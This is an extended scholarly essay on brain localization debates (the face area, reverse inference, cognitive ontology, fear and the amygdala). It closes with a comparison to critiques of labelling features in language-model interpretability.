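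*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) followed up this result in more patients, with 52 stimulated sites in the fusiform region, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only when face-selective sites received real current, and not at every such site. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they couldn't run fully controlled experiments at the bedside.

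Stimulation is also limited because its effects can reach beyond the stimulated site, much as Flourens complained that current spreads. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) reports that, in a patient with electrodes deep in the brain, stimulating any of four face-selective regions weakened face-selective activity in distant regions, including some on the other side of the brain. When stimulation makes a face look distorted, the cause may therefore be a disturbance of the whole network. As Hughlings Jackson warned about speech, showing that a site matters for seeing faces does not show that seeing faces happens there.

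### Haxby's distributed patterns

A contrast shows where the response to a category is strongest. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), James Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues asked whether the weaker responses elsewhere also carry information. They scanned six people viewing eight categories of image: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures.

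They split each person's scans into two halves and treated the responses of all the relevant voxels as a pattern. To distinguish chairs from shoes, for instance, they correlated the chair pattern from one half with the chair and shoe patterns from the other. The comparison counted as correct if the two chair patterns correlated more strongly with each other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

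| Voxels in the analysis | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| All voxels in the lower temporal lobe that distinguished between categories | 96% |
| The same, without voxels that responded most to either category in the comparison | 94% |
| Only voxels that responded most to faces | 83% |

Haxby and colleagues concluded that the face area is part of a wider map of the shapes of all objects and is not dedicated to faces. On this view, the brain represents a shoe by a pattern of strong and weak responses across the map, much as it represents a colour by the balance of responses from several kinds of cell.

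Kanwisher and Yovel reply that even if researchers can identify a shoe from a pattern of activity, the brain may not use that pattern to recognize shoes. Some people with prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition after brain damage, still seem to recognize objects normally, so whatever they have lost is not necessary for recognizing objects. Kanwisher and Yovel also suspect that the weak responses to objects are partly an artefact of large voxels, which mix the face area with its neighbours. Bodies seemed to activate the face area until a scan with smaller voxels separated it from an adjacent area for bodies. Two studies, one in people and one in monkeys, found no information in face-selective patches about which non-face object was in view. Haxby's group later agreed that regions that respond most strongly to faces are poorly suited to classifying other objects. In 2001 the group had already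 acknowledged that its results left unclear how an injury could impair only face recognition.

Cowell and Cottrell trained a single artificial network on six categories of photograph and applied pattern analyses to its activity. The results were consistent with both Haxby's findings and those of a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher, which had seemed to contradict his. If one system can produce both sets of results, we can't tell from either set whether a system has specialized parts.

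### Gauthier's expertise account

Isabel Gauthier accepts that the area responds strongly to faces but disputes the reason. In *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* (2017), she argues that people with enough practice use the area to tell apart individuals that share the same parts in the same arrangement. Faces are the one category with which nearly everyone has this practice. In the terms used earlier for feature labels, she accepts the response claim but rejects the category claim. On her account, "face area" correctly describes what usually activates the region, but the region's function is not specific to faces.

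Gauthier's first imaging evidence came from Greebles, computer-generated objects with a few parts in a common layout. As volunteers learned to recognize individual Greebles, their face areas came to respond more to upright Greebles than to inverted ones. Kanwisher objected that Greebles look like faces. The two researchers then jointly designed an experiment using birds and cars, which resemble neither faces nor each other. Gauthier scanned 16 bird and car experts, and Kanwisher scanned three more. In every expert, the face area responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects, as Kanwisher expected. But it also responded more to cars than to birds in the car experts, and the reverse in the bird experts.

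Gauthier published the result in 2000, and by her account Kanwisher chose not to be an author. Gauthier also says that Kanwisher helped plan a replication by Yaoda Xu but declined to be an author of that too. In 2005, the replication again found an expertise effect. Each side has since answered the other's main objections.

| Kanwisher and Yovel's objection | Gauthier's answer |
|---|---|
| The effect is small, and faces still produce at least twice the response of any object of expertise. | Across several studies of car experts, skill with cars and the area's response to cars correlate at about 0.54, a fairly strong relationship. |
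| Experts simply pay more attention to the things they love. | When researchers made cars irrelevant to the task, the effect shrank in most areas but remained strong in the middle of the face area. |
| Expertise has effects in other areas too, sometimes larger ones. | Knowing about cars involves many visual processes, and faces also activate several areas. |
| Some studies found no effect. | One study showed antique cars to people whose skill it had measured with modern cars; two others trained only six and nine people. |

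Both sides can be right about the size of the effect because they measure different things. A correlation of 0.54 means that people who are better at recognizing cars tend to have face areas that respond more to cars. This can be true even if everyone's face areas respond far less to cars than to faces. Gauthier replies that nobody knows how much experience with cars would equal a lifetime of looking at faces.

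Patients with brain damage are a harder problem for her account. Kanwisher and Yovel describe a man known as CK, who recognized faces normally but had severe trouble with objects. He had collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart. If he had used the same mechanism for faces and toy soldiers, he should have kept both skills or lost both.

Gauthier can answer that only certain kinds of expertise use the face area. She notes that experts in reading letters or musical notation use other areas, which her account allows for because readers don't practise telling individuals apart. This answer could become an excuse like those of the phrenologists, but Gauthier has an independent check. People tend to process a face as a whole, so they find it hard to judge the top half while ignoring the bottom. She predicts that the face area will respond to an object of expertise only when people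 process that object in the same holistic way, and researchers can test for holistic processing outside the scanner. Kanwisher and Yovel dispute much of the evidence that training produces such effects.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work concerns how the region develops. Gauthier had cited a 2017 scan of babies aged four to six months that found no area more active for faces than for objects. In 2022 Heather Kosakowski and colleagues, using better equipment, found face-selective responses in babies under a year old. This makes it less likely that the region needs many years of practice, although even a young baby has seen a lot of faces. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught people who had been blind from early in life to recognize simple faces through a device that turns shapes into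 sounds. They found that these sounds preferentially activated the left face area. The region can apparently develop a preference for faces without ordinary visual experience, although these volunteers had practised with the shapes.

*Gyral crowns contribute to the cortical infrastructure of human face processing* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,000 people in which the "face area" consisted of two regions with different structure and connections. According to *Ultra-high resolution imaging of laminar thickness in face-selective cortex in autism* (2025), effects of expertise are more closely tied to the region nearer the front. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have arisen because researchers averaged the two regions or measured different ones.

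The boundary between faces and everything else is also less sharp than a simple contrast suggests. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, re-examined scans of three people who had viewed pictures of 720 kinds of thing. The average response to nine face-related concepts was well above the average response to nine objects, as in the classic studies. But when they ranked all 720, the responses fell off gradually, with no gap where faces ended. They do not dispute that the classic results are reliable, but they argue that researchers who compare a few categories from opposite ends of a continuous range will always see a division. They would prefer to describe such regions by the behaviour they support.

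A study in monkeys suggests that each side may be right about a different moment. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from cells in face-selective patches while monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each cell, they worked out which combination of visual features made it respond most, once from the faces and once from the objects. If a cell processes faces the same way as other objects, the two combinations should match.

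They did agree from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. In this period the cells seemed to use a general code that helps detect whether a face is present. Then, within 20 milliseconds, the cells' preferences changed together, and in about 62% of the cells in one patch they reversed along the main dimensions of the general code. The cells also began to respond to finer features that distinguish one face from another. None of these changes happened for other objects. fMRI could not have revealed the switch, because it measures blood flow, which changes over seconds.

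Shi and colleagues write that their results resolve the debate over whether the area's code is general or specific to faces. The results are strong evidence for a face-specific stage, at least in monkeys. But the researchers did not train the monkeys to become experts on another category, so they have not ruled out Gauthier's explanation of how such a stage arises. The patches were also less uniform than some earlier reports suggested. Doris Tsao, a co-author of this study, and other colleagues had earlier found that 97% of the visually responsive cells in such patches were selective for faces. In the new recordings, only a little over half passed a modest threshold for selectivity.

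Behavioural researchers still consider the question open. *Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (TDCS) at Fp3–Fp2* (September 2026) describes it as unresolved for the inversion effect, the unusually large loss of accuracy when people try to recognize an upside-down face. It cites reviews that found weaker and less consistent holistic effects for other objects, but also experiments in which brief exposure to a family of checkerboard patterns was enough to produce an inversion effect. *Category specificity in holistic processing* (April 2026) discusses evidence that faces and written words interfere with each other when people view them together, as they might if the two shared some mental resources.

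### Uttal's charge of a new phrenology

In 2001, at the height of the face dispute, the psychologist William Uttal published *The New Phrenology*, an attack on the whole attempt to localize higher mental processes. According to Kljajevic's 2002 review, also titled *The New Phrenology*, Uttal objected to the method because the threshold for colouring a voxel is partly arbitrary, averaging hides differences between people, and the borders between regions are fuzzy. He also argued that even the simplest kind of learning involves several brain regions.

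Uttal's main objection would remain even with a perfect scanner. He argues that psychologists have not defined the processes they want to locate, and that dividing the mind into components is "at best a methodological convenience and at worst a seriously misleading intellectual artifice". Herbart made the same complaint about faculties. A researcher who contrasts a "memory" task with a control task will find some region where activity differs, and may take it as proof that memory is a single thing.

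The usual answer is that specialized regions, unlike Gall's organs, are replicable. Kanwisher and Yovel write that they can find the face area in almost every healthy person with a short localizer scan. Many other laboratories have found it too, including Gauthier's, which had good reason to report a failure. Kanwisher, Tsao and Winrich Freiwald won the 2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience for discovering the system of face areas.

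This is a good answer to the charge that imaging is phrenology with better machines, because it shows that researchers have corrected Gall's measure and can recognize a counter-example. It is a weaker answer to Uttal's complaint about categories. For more than two decades, Kanwisher and Gauthier agreed on where the area was and roughly how it responded to faces, but disagreed about whether its function was to perceive faces or to distinguish familiar, similar things. Replicating the contrast could not resolve the disagreement, because both accounts predict its result.

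Uttal overstates his case, though, when he concludes that mental processes cannot be analysed at all. Psychologists can constrain their theories with behavioural findings, such as the effect of turning a face upside down, and then test whether a brain region shows the same effect. The face area responds less to inverted faces, which gives researchers a reason beyond the original contrast to connect it with how people see faces.

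### Reverse inference

In a localizer, researchers control what people see and record where the brain responds. Many also reason in the opposite direction, inferring from activity in a region that a particular mental process is taking place. Poldrack calls this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). One of his examples is a rat study that found more activity in the striatum, a region other researchers had linked to reward, in mothers suckling their pups than in rats on cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

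The inference would be valid if only reward activated the striatum. If other processes activate it too, the conclusion does not follow, just as wet grass does not prove that it has rained. Wet grass is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack uses Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence an active region provides. For a mental process $M$ and activity $A$ in a region,

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

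Here $P(M)$ is the prior, the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that the process is occurring. $P(A \mid M)$ is the probability that the region is active when the process is occurring, and $P(A \mid \text{not } M)$ is the probability that it is active when the process is not. The result, $P(M \mid A)$, is the probability that the process is occurring, given that the region is active.

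Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for contrasts that activated a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area. The database contained 3,222 contrasts, which its curators had coded by topic.

| Type of contrast | Region active | Region not active | Total | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 | 19.1% |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 8.5% |

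If language is as likely as not before the scan, the prior is 0.5, and

$$P(\text{language} \mid A) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

Finding Broca's area active therefore raises the probability that language is involved from 50% to 69%. Poldrack also reports this as a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Here it is 0.191 divided by 0.085, or about 2.3. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

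The answer depends heavily on the prior. If there is a 20% chance that a task involves language, activity in Broca's area raises it only to about 36%. Of the 365 contrasts in the database that activated the region, only 166, or 45%, were about language. Researchers are most tempted to use reverse inference when they need to explain an unexpected result, and in those cases the prior is often low.

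Researchers can make the inference stronger by choosing a more selective region. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, which would turn even odds into a probability of 82%. With a 40-millimetre cube, it fell to 1.7. The area researchers usually call Broca's is about as large as a 28-millimetre cube, so activity somewhere within it is not very informative. Activity in the face area is probably better evidence that someone is looking at a face, since few other things produce a strong response there, although it would be weaker evidence in a car expert.

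Behavioural evidence can also raise the prior probability that a task engages a particular mental process. Poldrack discusses a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from active brain regions that certain moral dilemmas engage emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of an action such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to reject it. This delay fits an emotional conflict, and it supports the same conclusion without relying on what the active regions usually do.

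All these figures depend on how the curators coded the experiments. Volunteers who silently repeat a list of numbers in a memory task are probably using language, but a curator could reasonably file the task under memory alone. Broca's area would then appear less selective for language than it is. Bayes' rule can be used to measure how well activity in a region predicts a category, but not to test whether the category is a good one. Poldrack considers the database's categories too coarse to match the organization of the mind, and argues that strong reverse inferences will require a better cognitive ontology, a detailed list of mental processes and the relations between them.

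### The phone that people loved

In a 2011 *New York Times* article, the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom made an especially weak reverse inference. He wrote that he had scanned eight men and eight women while they saw and heard a ringing iPhone. The phone activated the insula, a fold of cortex deep inside the brain that Lindstrom associated with love and compassion. He concluded that his volunteers loved their phones and were not addicted to them.

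In *NYT Letter to the Editor*, Poldrack (2011) published the full text of a reply that he and many other neuroscientists, including Kanwisher, had sent to the New York Times. They pointed out that as many as a third of all imaging studies find activity in the insula, and that in decision-making studies this activity is more often associated with negative emotions than positive ones. Lindstrom had not published the study, so nobody could check it.

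Bayes' rule shows how little insula activity could reveal, even on assumptions that favour Lindstrom. If love always activates the insula, and it is active a third of the time otherwise, the Bayes factor is 3. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that people love their phones as they love their families should raise that to about 14% after seeing the scan. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the tasks that researchers choose to study are not a fair sample of what people do all day. Yarkoni (2011) accepted this point from one of his readers in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*.

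In 2007 the same newspaper had printed a similar article by researchers who scanned voters looking at presidential candidates. As quoted in Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, the researchers took activity in the insula as evidence that some voters felt disgust at John Edwards. Yarkoni explains the iPhone result without assuming love or disgust. He suggests that a ringing phone catches people's attention, and he would expect almost any sudden sound or picture to activate the insula.

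## Revising the mental categories: three views among neuroscientists

Researchers have inferred love, disgust and attention from activity in the insula. They may have inferred too much from one active region, but the categories could also be wrong. Perhaps the insula does a single job that contributes to all three, such as keeping track of the state of the body, and everyday language has no short name for it. The cognitive ontology problem arises when the categories in a science's cognitive ontology match brain regions poorly. Researchers then have to decide whether the error is in their measurements, the way they divide up the brain, or the list of categories itself.

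Mental categories often match brain regions poorly. Traditional theories treat naming pictures, telling braille patterns apart and deciding whether words rhyme as different abilities, yet all three activate some of the same regions. Experiments meant to test a single ability can also activate different regions. In *The Debate on Cognitive Ontology*, Viola traces the expectation of one region per function back to phrenology. Some researchers keep the familiar categories and try to measure them better. Others revise the categories to fit brain data, and still others doubt that a region has the same single function in every situation.

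### Keeping the familiar categories

A mental category may be valid even if it matches brain areas poorly. In 1993 Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez pointed out that nobody should expect to find a "tennis forehand area" in the brain. A forehand is a good category for a tennis coach, but hitting one takes vision, planning and movement. Many of the tasks that volunteers perform in scanners also combine several processes. Researchers who keep the familiar categories therefore look for tasks that separate these processes, and for finer measurements.

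Some philosophers deny that mental categories have to match the brain. Figdor (2011), in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*, argues that developing a cognitive ontology and finding its processes in the brain are independent goals. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), accepts many correlations between mental and neural categories but rejects a wholesale identification of the two. For example, psychologists might distinguish two kinds of memory because people lose them at different rates. That would be a good reason to distinguish them even if brain scans showed the same regions active in both.

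Figdor also holds that an adequate list of mental processes depends on an adequate list of tasks, since researchers study the processes through what people do. Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, turns this idea into a practical method that weighs several criteria to find the best way to organize behaviour. Francken expects the method to produce narrower concepts that depend more on context, so some familiar categories would probably have to be changed or dropped.

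Careless researchers can use this approach to protect any category from disproof. When "memory" fails to match a region, they can always say that the task was impure, much as phrenologists said that another organ had interfered. This answer is reasonable only if they can describe a purer task and will accept the result if "memory" fails to match a region there too.

### Letting brain data change the categories

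In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston made an influential case for revising the mental categories. They argued that a good label for a brain region should explain every pattern of activity in it. One part of the fusiform gyrus is active in so many tasks that no familiar label covers them all. The tasks all seemed to require people to combine perception with movement, so Price and Friston proposed "sensorimotor integration". With labels like this, researchers could predict which regions a process will activate and also safely infer the process from the active region (reverse inference).

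Poldrack reached a similar conclusion in *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010). He argued that the usual brain-mapping strategies may be fundamentally unable to show that a region is selective for one process, and that researchers need a formal description of mental processes. His Cognitive Atlas is an online database of these processes, the tasks that measure them, and the relations between them, such as one process being a kind or a part of another. Much of this work involves clarifying what terms mean. "Working memory", for instance, can mean holding information in mind, manipulating it or, in some animal research, remembering something that matters only for the current trial.

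In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues used brain data to test a group of terms for cognitive control, the ability to direct one's behaviour towards a goal. They gathered published results for terms such as working memory, response selection, response inhibition (holding back an action) and task switching. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to match patterns of brain activity to these terms. If two terms refer to the same process, the classifier should be unable to tell them apart. It could distinguish most of the terms but did poorly on task switching. Perhaps people switch tasks by using the other processes on the list rather than a separate one.

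Figdor's point about tasks, made in reply to this study, suggests another explanation. A typical switching task also requires people to hold back the response they have just been practising, so the program could confuse switching with inhibition even if the two processes are distinct. Success in separating two terms is ambiguous too, since a classifier might do so only because one group of researchers used pictures and the other used words.

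In 2021 Elizabeth Beam and colleagues went further and built a new set of categories. They analysed the text and reported brain locations of nearly 20,000 imaging articles, and grouped brain structures with the mental terms that tended to occur with them. When they tested the groups on articles they had set aside, the links between terms and structures held up better than those in two expert-written frameworks, one for brain research and one for psychiatric diagnosis. Yet the new categories are mostly familiar, and include memory, reward, vision and language. The method could only regroup words that neuroscientists already used, so it couldn't introduce a category they had no word for.

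### Doubting that a region has one function

Michael Anderson thinks it is a mistake to search for a single correct label for each brain region. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning usually put existing circuits to new uses instead of building new ones. He set out the theory in 2010 and developed it in the book *After Phrenology* (2014). In a review of 1,469 imaging experiments, he sorted the tasks into eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them. Anderson concluded that tasks differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together. He proposes describing each region by a profile of its activity across many domains.

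One of his examples is Broca's area, which contributes to language but also to preparing movements and ordering actions. Price and Friston would look for one abstract function behind all of these. The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2012 that such functions are unlikely to tell us much about the mind. Almost everything people do in a scanner requires them to perceive something and respond to it, so someone who learns that a region performs "sensorimotor integration" still knows very little about how people read. If a label fits every task, a researcher can be certain that it applies whenever the region is active, but only because it rules out so little.

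Klein would instead assign functions to a region according to what the rest of the brain is doing. For example, Broca's area might help process grammar when it works with regions that handle speech sounds, and help plan a gesture when it works with motor regions. Researchers could then make better inferences by looking at the whole combination of active regions.

Some of the overlap that Anderson found may come from coarse measurement. For example, bodies seemed to activate the face area until researchers used smaller voxels. The face area is also a difficult case for the theory because it responds strongly to very little besides faces. And if a region's function depends on context, a researcher can explain any result by assigning a new function to each new combination of regions. Such a claim is testable only if it specifies the combination and the function in advance.

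### Fear and the amygdala

The amygdala is an almond-shaped group of cells deep in each temporal lobe. In the 1980s Joseph LeDoux and others showed that it helps produce a rat's reaction to a tone previously paired with an electric shock. The rat freezes, and its heart rate and blood pressure change. Electrically stimulating the amygdala also makes rats retreat. People with a damaged amygdala sweat less in response to a warning signal and often have trouble recognizing fear in faces. One woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides reported no fear when researchers brought her close to snakes and spiders.

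Imaging studies also seemed to link fear to the amygdala. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a first meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 55 studies that found this link, and a second, of 106 studies, that partly confirmed the first one's results. Many researchers came to treat the amygdala as the brain's fear centre, or at least as the hub of a fear circuit.

Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, tested this claim and similar ones about disgust, anger and sadness. They required a fear region to be consistent, meaning that its activity increases in every instance of fear, and specific, meaning that its activity increases only in fear. According to their *Supplementary Materials*, they used 240 contrasts from 91 studies published between 1993 and 2007. Each contrast compared anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness with a neutral condition.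 They analysed feeling an emotion separately from perceiving it in someone's face, body or voice.

In one test, they checked whether an emotion activated a voxel more consistently than the other emotions did, after allowing for how much each emotion activates the brain in general. In another, they checked only whether a larger share of the contrasts for that emotion had activity near the voxel. The table gives the number of amygdala voxels that passed each test.

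| Emotion | Relative test, left / right | Simple test, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving fear | 361 / 250 | 0 / 0 |
| Feeling fear | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Perceiving sadness | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Feeling disgust | 126 / 121 | 52 / 59 |

Perceiving fear did well on the relative test, but the share of its contrasts that activated the amygdala was not significantly larger than the share for other emotions. Feeling fear passed neither test. Feeling disgust did best, though other emotions activated the same voxels. Every brain region that was active for one of the five emotions was also active for at least one other.

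Lindquist and colleagues conclude from the simple test that the amygdala voxels were "equally likely" to be active for other emotions. This is a little too strong, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the shares are equal. But they also explain well why perceiving fear stood out. In 53 of its 57 contrasts, volunteers saw startled faces, which are unusual as well as frightened. Novel and uncertain things activate the amygdala even when they aren't frightening, and its response fades quickly as people get used to them.

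#### Fear as a construction

Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of Lindquist's co-authors, explains these results by arguing that fear is not a basic unit of the mind. On her constructionist account, the brain produces emotions from ingredients that it also uses for other purposes. One is core affect, a sense of the body's state as pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. Another is conceptualization, which uses past experience to interpret that state. Attention and emotion words also contribute. Someone whose heart races before a job interview might interpret the feeling as fear, excitement or the effect of too much coffee. The amygdala contributes to core affect by signalling that something may be important when the rest of the brain can't yet predict what it means.

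An earlier analysis gives this account some support. Kober and colleagues (2008) grouped brain regions by how often they were active together in studies of emotion, without first sorting the studies by emotion. They found six groups, including a "core limbic" group that contains the amygdala, a "cognitive/motor control" group and an "occipital/visual" group. None corresponds to fear, anger or any other emotion, so these categories differ from the inherited ones much more than Beam's do. But their names refer to anatomy or to broad functions that psychologists already recognized. Lindquist and colleagues later matched the groups to core affect, conceptualization and the other ingredients, which they had already derived from behavioural research.

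Lindquist and colleagues present the dispute as a continuation of the one between Gall and Herbart about faculties. In their view, theories of basic emotions treat fear and anger as mental faculties. They also ask what a fear circuit would be. A rat in danger may freeze, flee, attack, avoid a place or kick bedding at the threat. Different circuits control these actions, and some don't depend on the amygdala. If researchers call only the freezing circuit the fear circuit, they have to explain why a fleeing rat is not afraid. If they call all of them fear circuits, it is unclear what the word "fear" adds to the explanation.

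#### The defence of basic emotions

The journal printed the article with replies from other researchers. Ross Buck called the one-region-per-emotion theory a "straw man", because defenders of basic emotions, such as Jaak Panksepp, had proposed networks. Stephan Hamann reported that his meta-analysis with Katherine Vytal had found differences in brain activity between every pair of basic emotions. He had compared the emotions two at a time, whereas Lindquist's group compared each one with the average of the rest. Both methods are acceptable. Lindquist's group answered that Hamann's method can count nearby peaks of activity from one study as independent evidence. They added that even his analysis linked the left amygdala to anger and disgust as well as fear.

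Hamann also objected that the two theories were not tested equally. A theory that predicts several general ingredients in varying combinations fits many possible results, so it is harder to disprove than one that predicts a single region for fear. Lindquist and colleagues concede that their account is more flexible but say it has to be, because emotional reactions vary so much.

Other defenders would divide fear into smaller categories. People who are about to give a speech show reduced activity in the amygdala, which Lindquist's group counts against the fear theory. Glenn Weisfeld and Peter LaFreniere reply that the amygdala may handle fear of bodily harm, and that fear of embarrassment is different. They note that the amygdala has 15 parts, which imaging studies usually treat as one. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino agrees that everyday emotion words are too broad for science and expects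 several kinds of fear, each with its own network. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* defends the distinction between fear and anger by arguing that both can be unpleasant and intense, so describing emotions only by those two qualities leaves out an obvious difference between them.

Evidence from brain damage supports a division of this kind. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested three people without a working amygdala on either side, including the woman who had not feared the snakes. All three panicked when they inhaled air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for fear in general, though it may be necessary for fear of threats that people see or hear.

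In 2014 LeDoux himself revised the category, proposing that researchers reserve the word "fear" for the conscious feeling and say that the amygdala's circuits detect and respond to threats. Like Ferrier with Broca's region, he kept the location and changed the function. David Sander thinks that the amygdala detects whatever is relevant to a person's current concerns. Fionnuala Murphy and colleagues point out that anxious people show a stronger amygdala response to angry faces only when the faces are looking at them. The expression is the same either way, so the response seems to depend on how threatened people feel. But the result also fits Sander's proposal, because an angry person looking at you is more relevant to you than one looking away.

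The dispute over networks is harder to settle. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), to which Wager and Barrett both contributed, describes a model that identified which of five emotions a study had examined from its pattern of brain activity. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The patterns extended over many systems that also serve attention, memory and other processes. Both sides can claim this result, because Lindquist's group had already written that widely distributed patterns would fit the constructionist account, and Scarantino that networks for particular emotions would vindicate his. It would be more informative to know whether disturbing one of these patterns changes only the corresponding emotion, and whether fear of a snake and fear of debt share a pattern.

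### Testing a set of categories with its own data

The philosopher Bryce Gessell argues that more experiments of the usual kind won't show whether neuroscientists have the right categories. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, he imagines a researcher who secretly believes in the psychology of Immanuel Kant. Hermann scans people while they consider propositions and finds the areas active in Kant's "faculty of judgment". He also finds areas for Kant's forms of space and time. When his colleagues demand behavioural evidence, he produces it. They can't say why their own categories are better, since he has used the same methods and met the same standards.

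Like Uttal, Gessell points out that almost any two tasks will produce some difference in brain activity, so researchers will nearly always find a "neural correlate" of the category they started with, as Hermann would have for his. Successful studies, however many there are, therefore give little reason to prefer the current list to a rival, and anyone who cites them to defend the list is assuming what Hermann denies.

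He argues that data-driven methods have the same problem, because someone has to name what they find. He cites a 2017 study that extracted four networks from scans of people at rest, without using any psychological categories. The researchers called the networks "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual". These labels came from earlier experiments with tasks, so the interpretation relied on the old list of categories even though the structure may have been new.

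Gessell concludes that researchers should be instrumentalists about mental categories, treating them as more or less useful tools without assuming that one list is true. He makes a partial exception for projects that start from the evolution of simple behaviours or from complex natural behaviour. He thinks these projects have the best chance of finding a true list, if there is one, but he also thinks it is too early to judge them.

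He is right that finding a correlate is a very weak test. But data gathered using a set of categories can still count against them. Nearly all the studies in Lindquist's meta-analysis took fear, anger and disgust for granted, yet together they failed to show a brain region specific to any of them. Lenartowicz's group used studies of task switching and found reason to doubt that it was a separate process. In both cases, the researchers tested for more than whether some part of the brain was active. Gessell allows that brain data can help to compare individual categories, but denies that they can decide between whole lists of categories.

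Beam's group did compare whole lists, though, by testing how well each list's links between terms and structures held up in new articles. Other researchers could add Kant's faculties, Gall's faculties, or a random grouping as a baseline. We can't learn from the story of Hermann how Kant's list would do, because Gessell stipulates that the evidence on both sides is equal. His main real example is a Chinese personality inventory with traits such as "Ren Qing" (relationship orientation) and "Face", which the standard five-factor theory lacks. But the inventory also includes categories from the five-factor theory, so the two lists seem to complement each other more than they compete. The example also suggests that researchers can discover gaps in their own list.

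The circularity is still a problem for comparisons like Beam's, because the test articles used the vocabulary of present-day neuroscience, which favours a list built from that vocabulary. A fairer test would use outcomes that researchers can describe without choosing between the lists, such as how long people take to respond, whether a rat freezes or flees, or which skills a patient loses together. Kantians and their opponents could agree on these observations and then see whose categories predict them better. If two lists predicted them equally well, Gessell's instrumentalism would be a reasonable response.

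## The critics' case: feature labels repeat the mistake

People who label the features of a language model also need a list of categories, and they usually take it from everyday language. Critics object to this and to several ways people reason from the labels. But the leading critics don't seem to argue from Gall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from Craig Bennett's scan of a dead salmon, and lists reverse inference among the problems neuroscientists had to confront. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its warning on the history of brain cells that respond to faces. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points to a series of interpretability methods that briefly caused excitement and then disappointed. The comparison with phrenology is therefore a reconstruction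 that places the critics' arguments beside older objections they do not cite.

The critics make four charges, and a label can be open to one but not the others. The charges also affect different claims. Someone who labels a feature may be claiming that it responds to certain inputs, that it stands for a concept, that the model uses it for that concept, or that the concept is one of the model's own categories.

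### Renaming the ability

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the explanation that a language model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". He grants that this tells us something important about the form in which the model holds the information, but it leaves open how the model works out that a text is Arabic. The feature might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, in which case it would probably be active on Persian too. Or it might depend on Arabic grammar, which would be much harder to explain. A researcher could give it the same label in both cases.

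Locke's complaint about the digestive faculty has the same form. The Arabic feature is a slightly better answer than the digestive faculty because the claim that a model has one could be wrong. The model might recognise Arabic from many scattered cues, without any single direction for it. But when someone offers the label as the whole explanation, it only renames the ability.

Smith's larger target was an assumption he called the strong feature hypothesis. It starts from the modest claim, which he considered well supported, that models represent many things as directions in their activity. It adds that models represent everything this way, and that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the model completely. Some researchers had hoped to check a model's safety by going through such a list. Smith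 doubted that many of them would defend the hypothesis explicitly, but he thought their methods relied on it. For example, they judged a dictionary by how many of its features a person could understand from a few passages of text.

He gave two examples of things such a list could miss. One is the count that a computer program keeps when it repeats a step five times. The program needs this count, but the count corresponds to nothing in the text the program reads or writes. If a model has a feature like this, nobody will discover its purpose by reading the passages that activate it most.

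His other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another only because the search found better results after the first. In a sense AlphaZero knows that this move is better, but possibly no part of it contains the reason. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "tacit" for knowledge that a system has because of how it behaves as a whole. He would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, so the example shows only that a system can know something without having a feature for it.

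A longer list may not help either. A model might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary might learn nine entries instead of six, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". All nine labels would be accurate, but anyone who relied on them would miss that the model represents colour and shape separately. Phrenologists could lengthen their list of faculties in much the same way.

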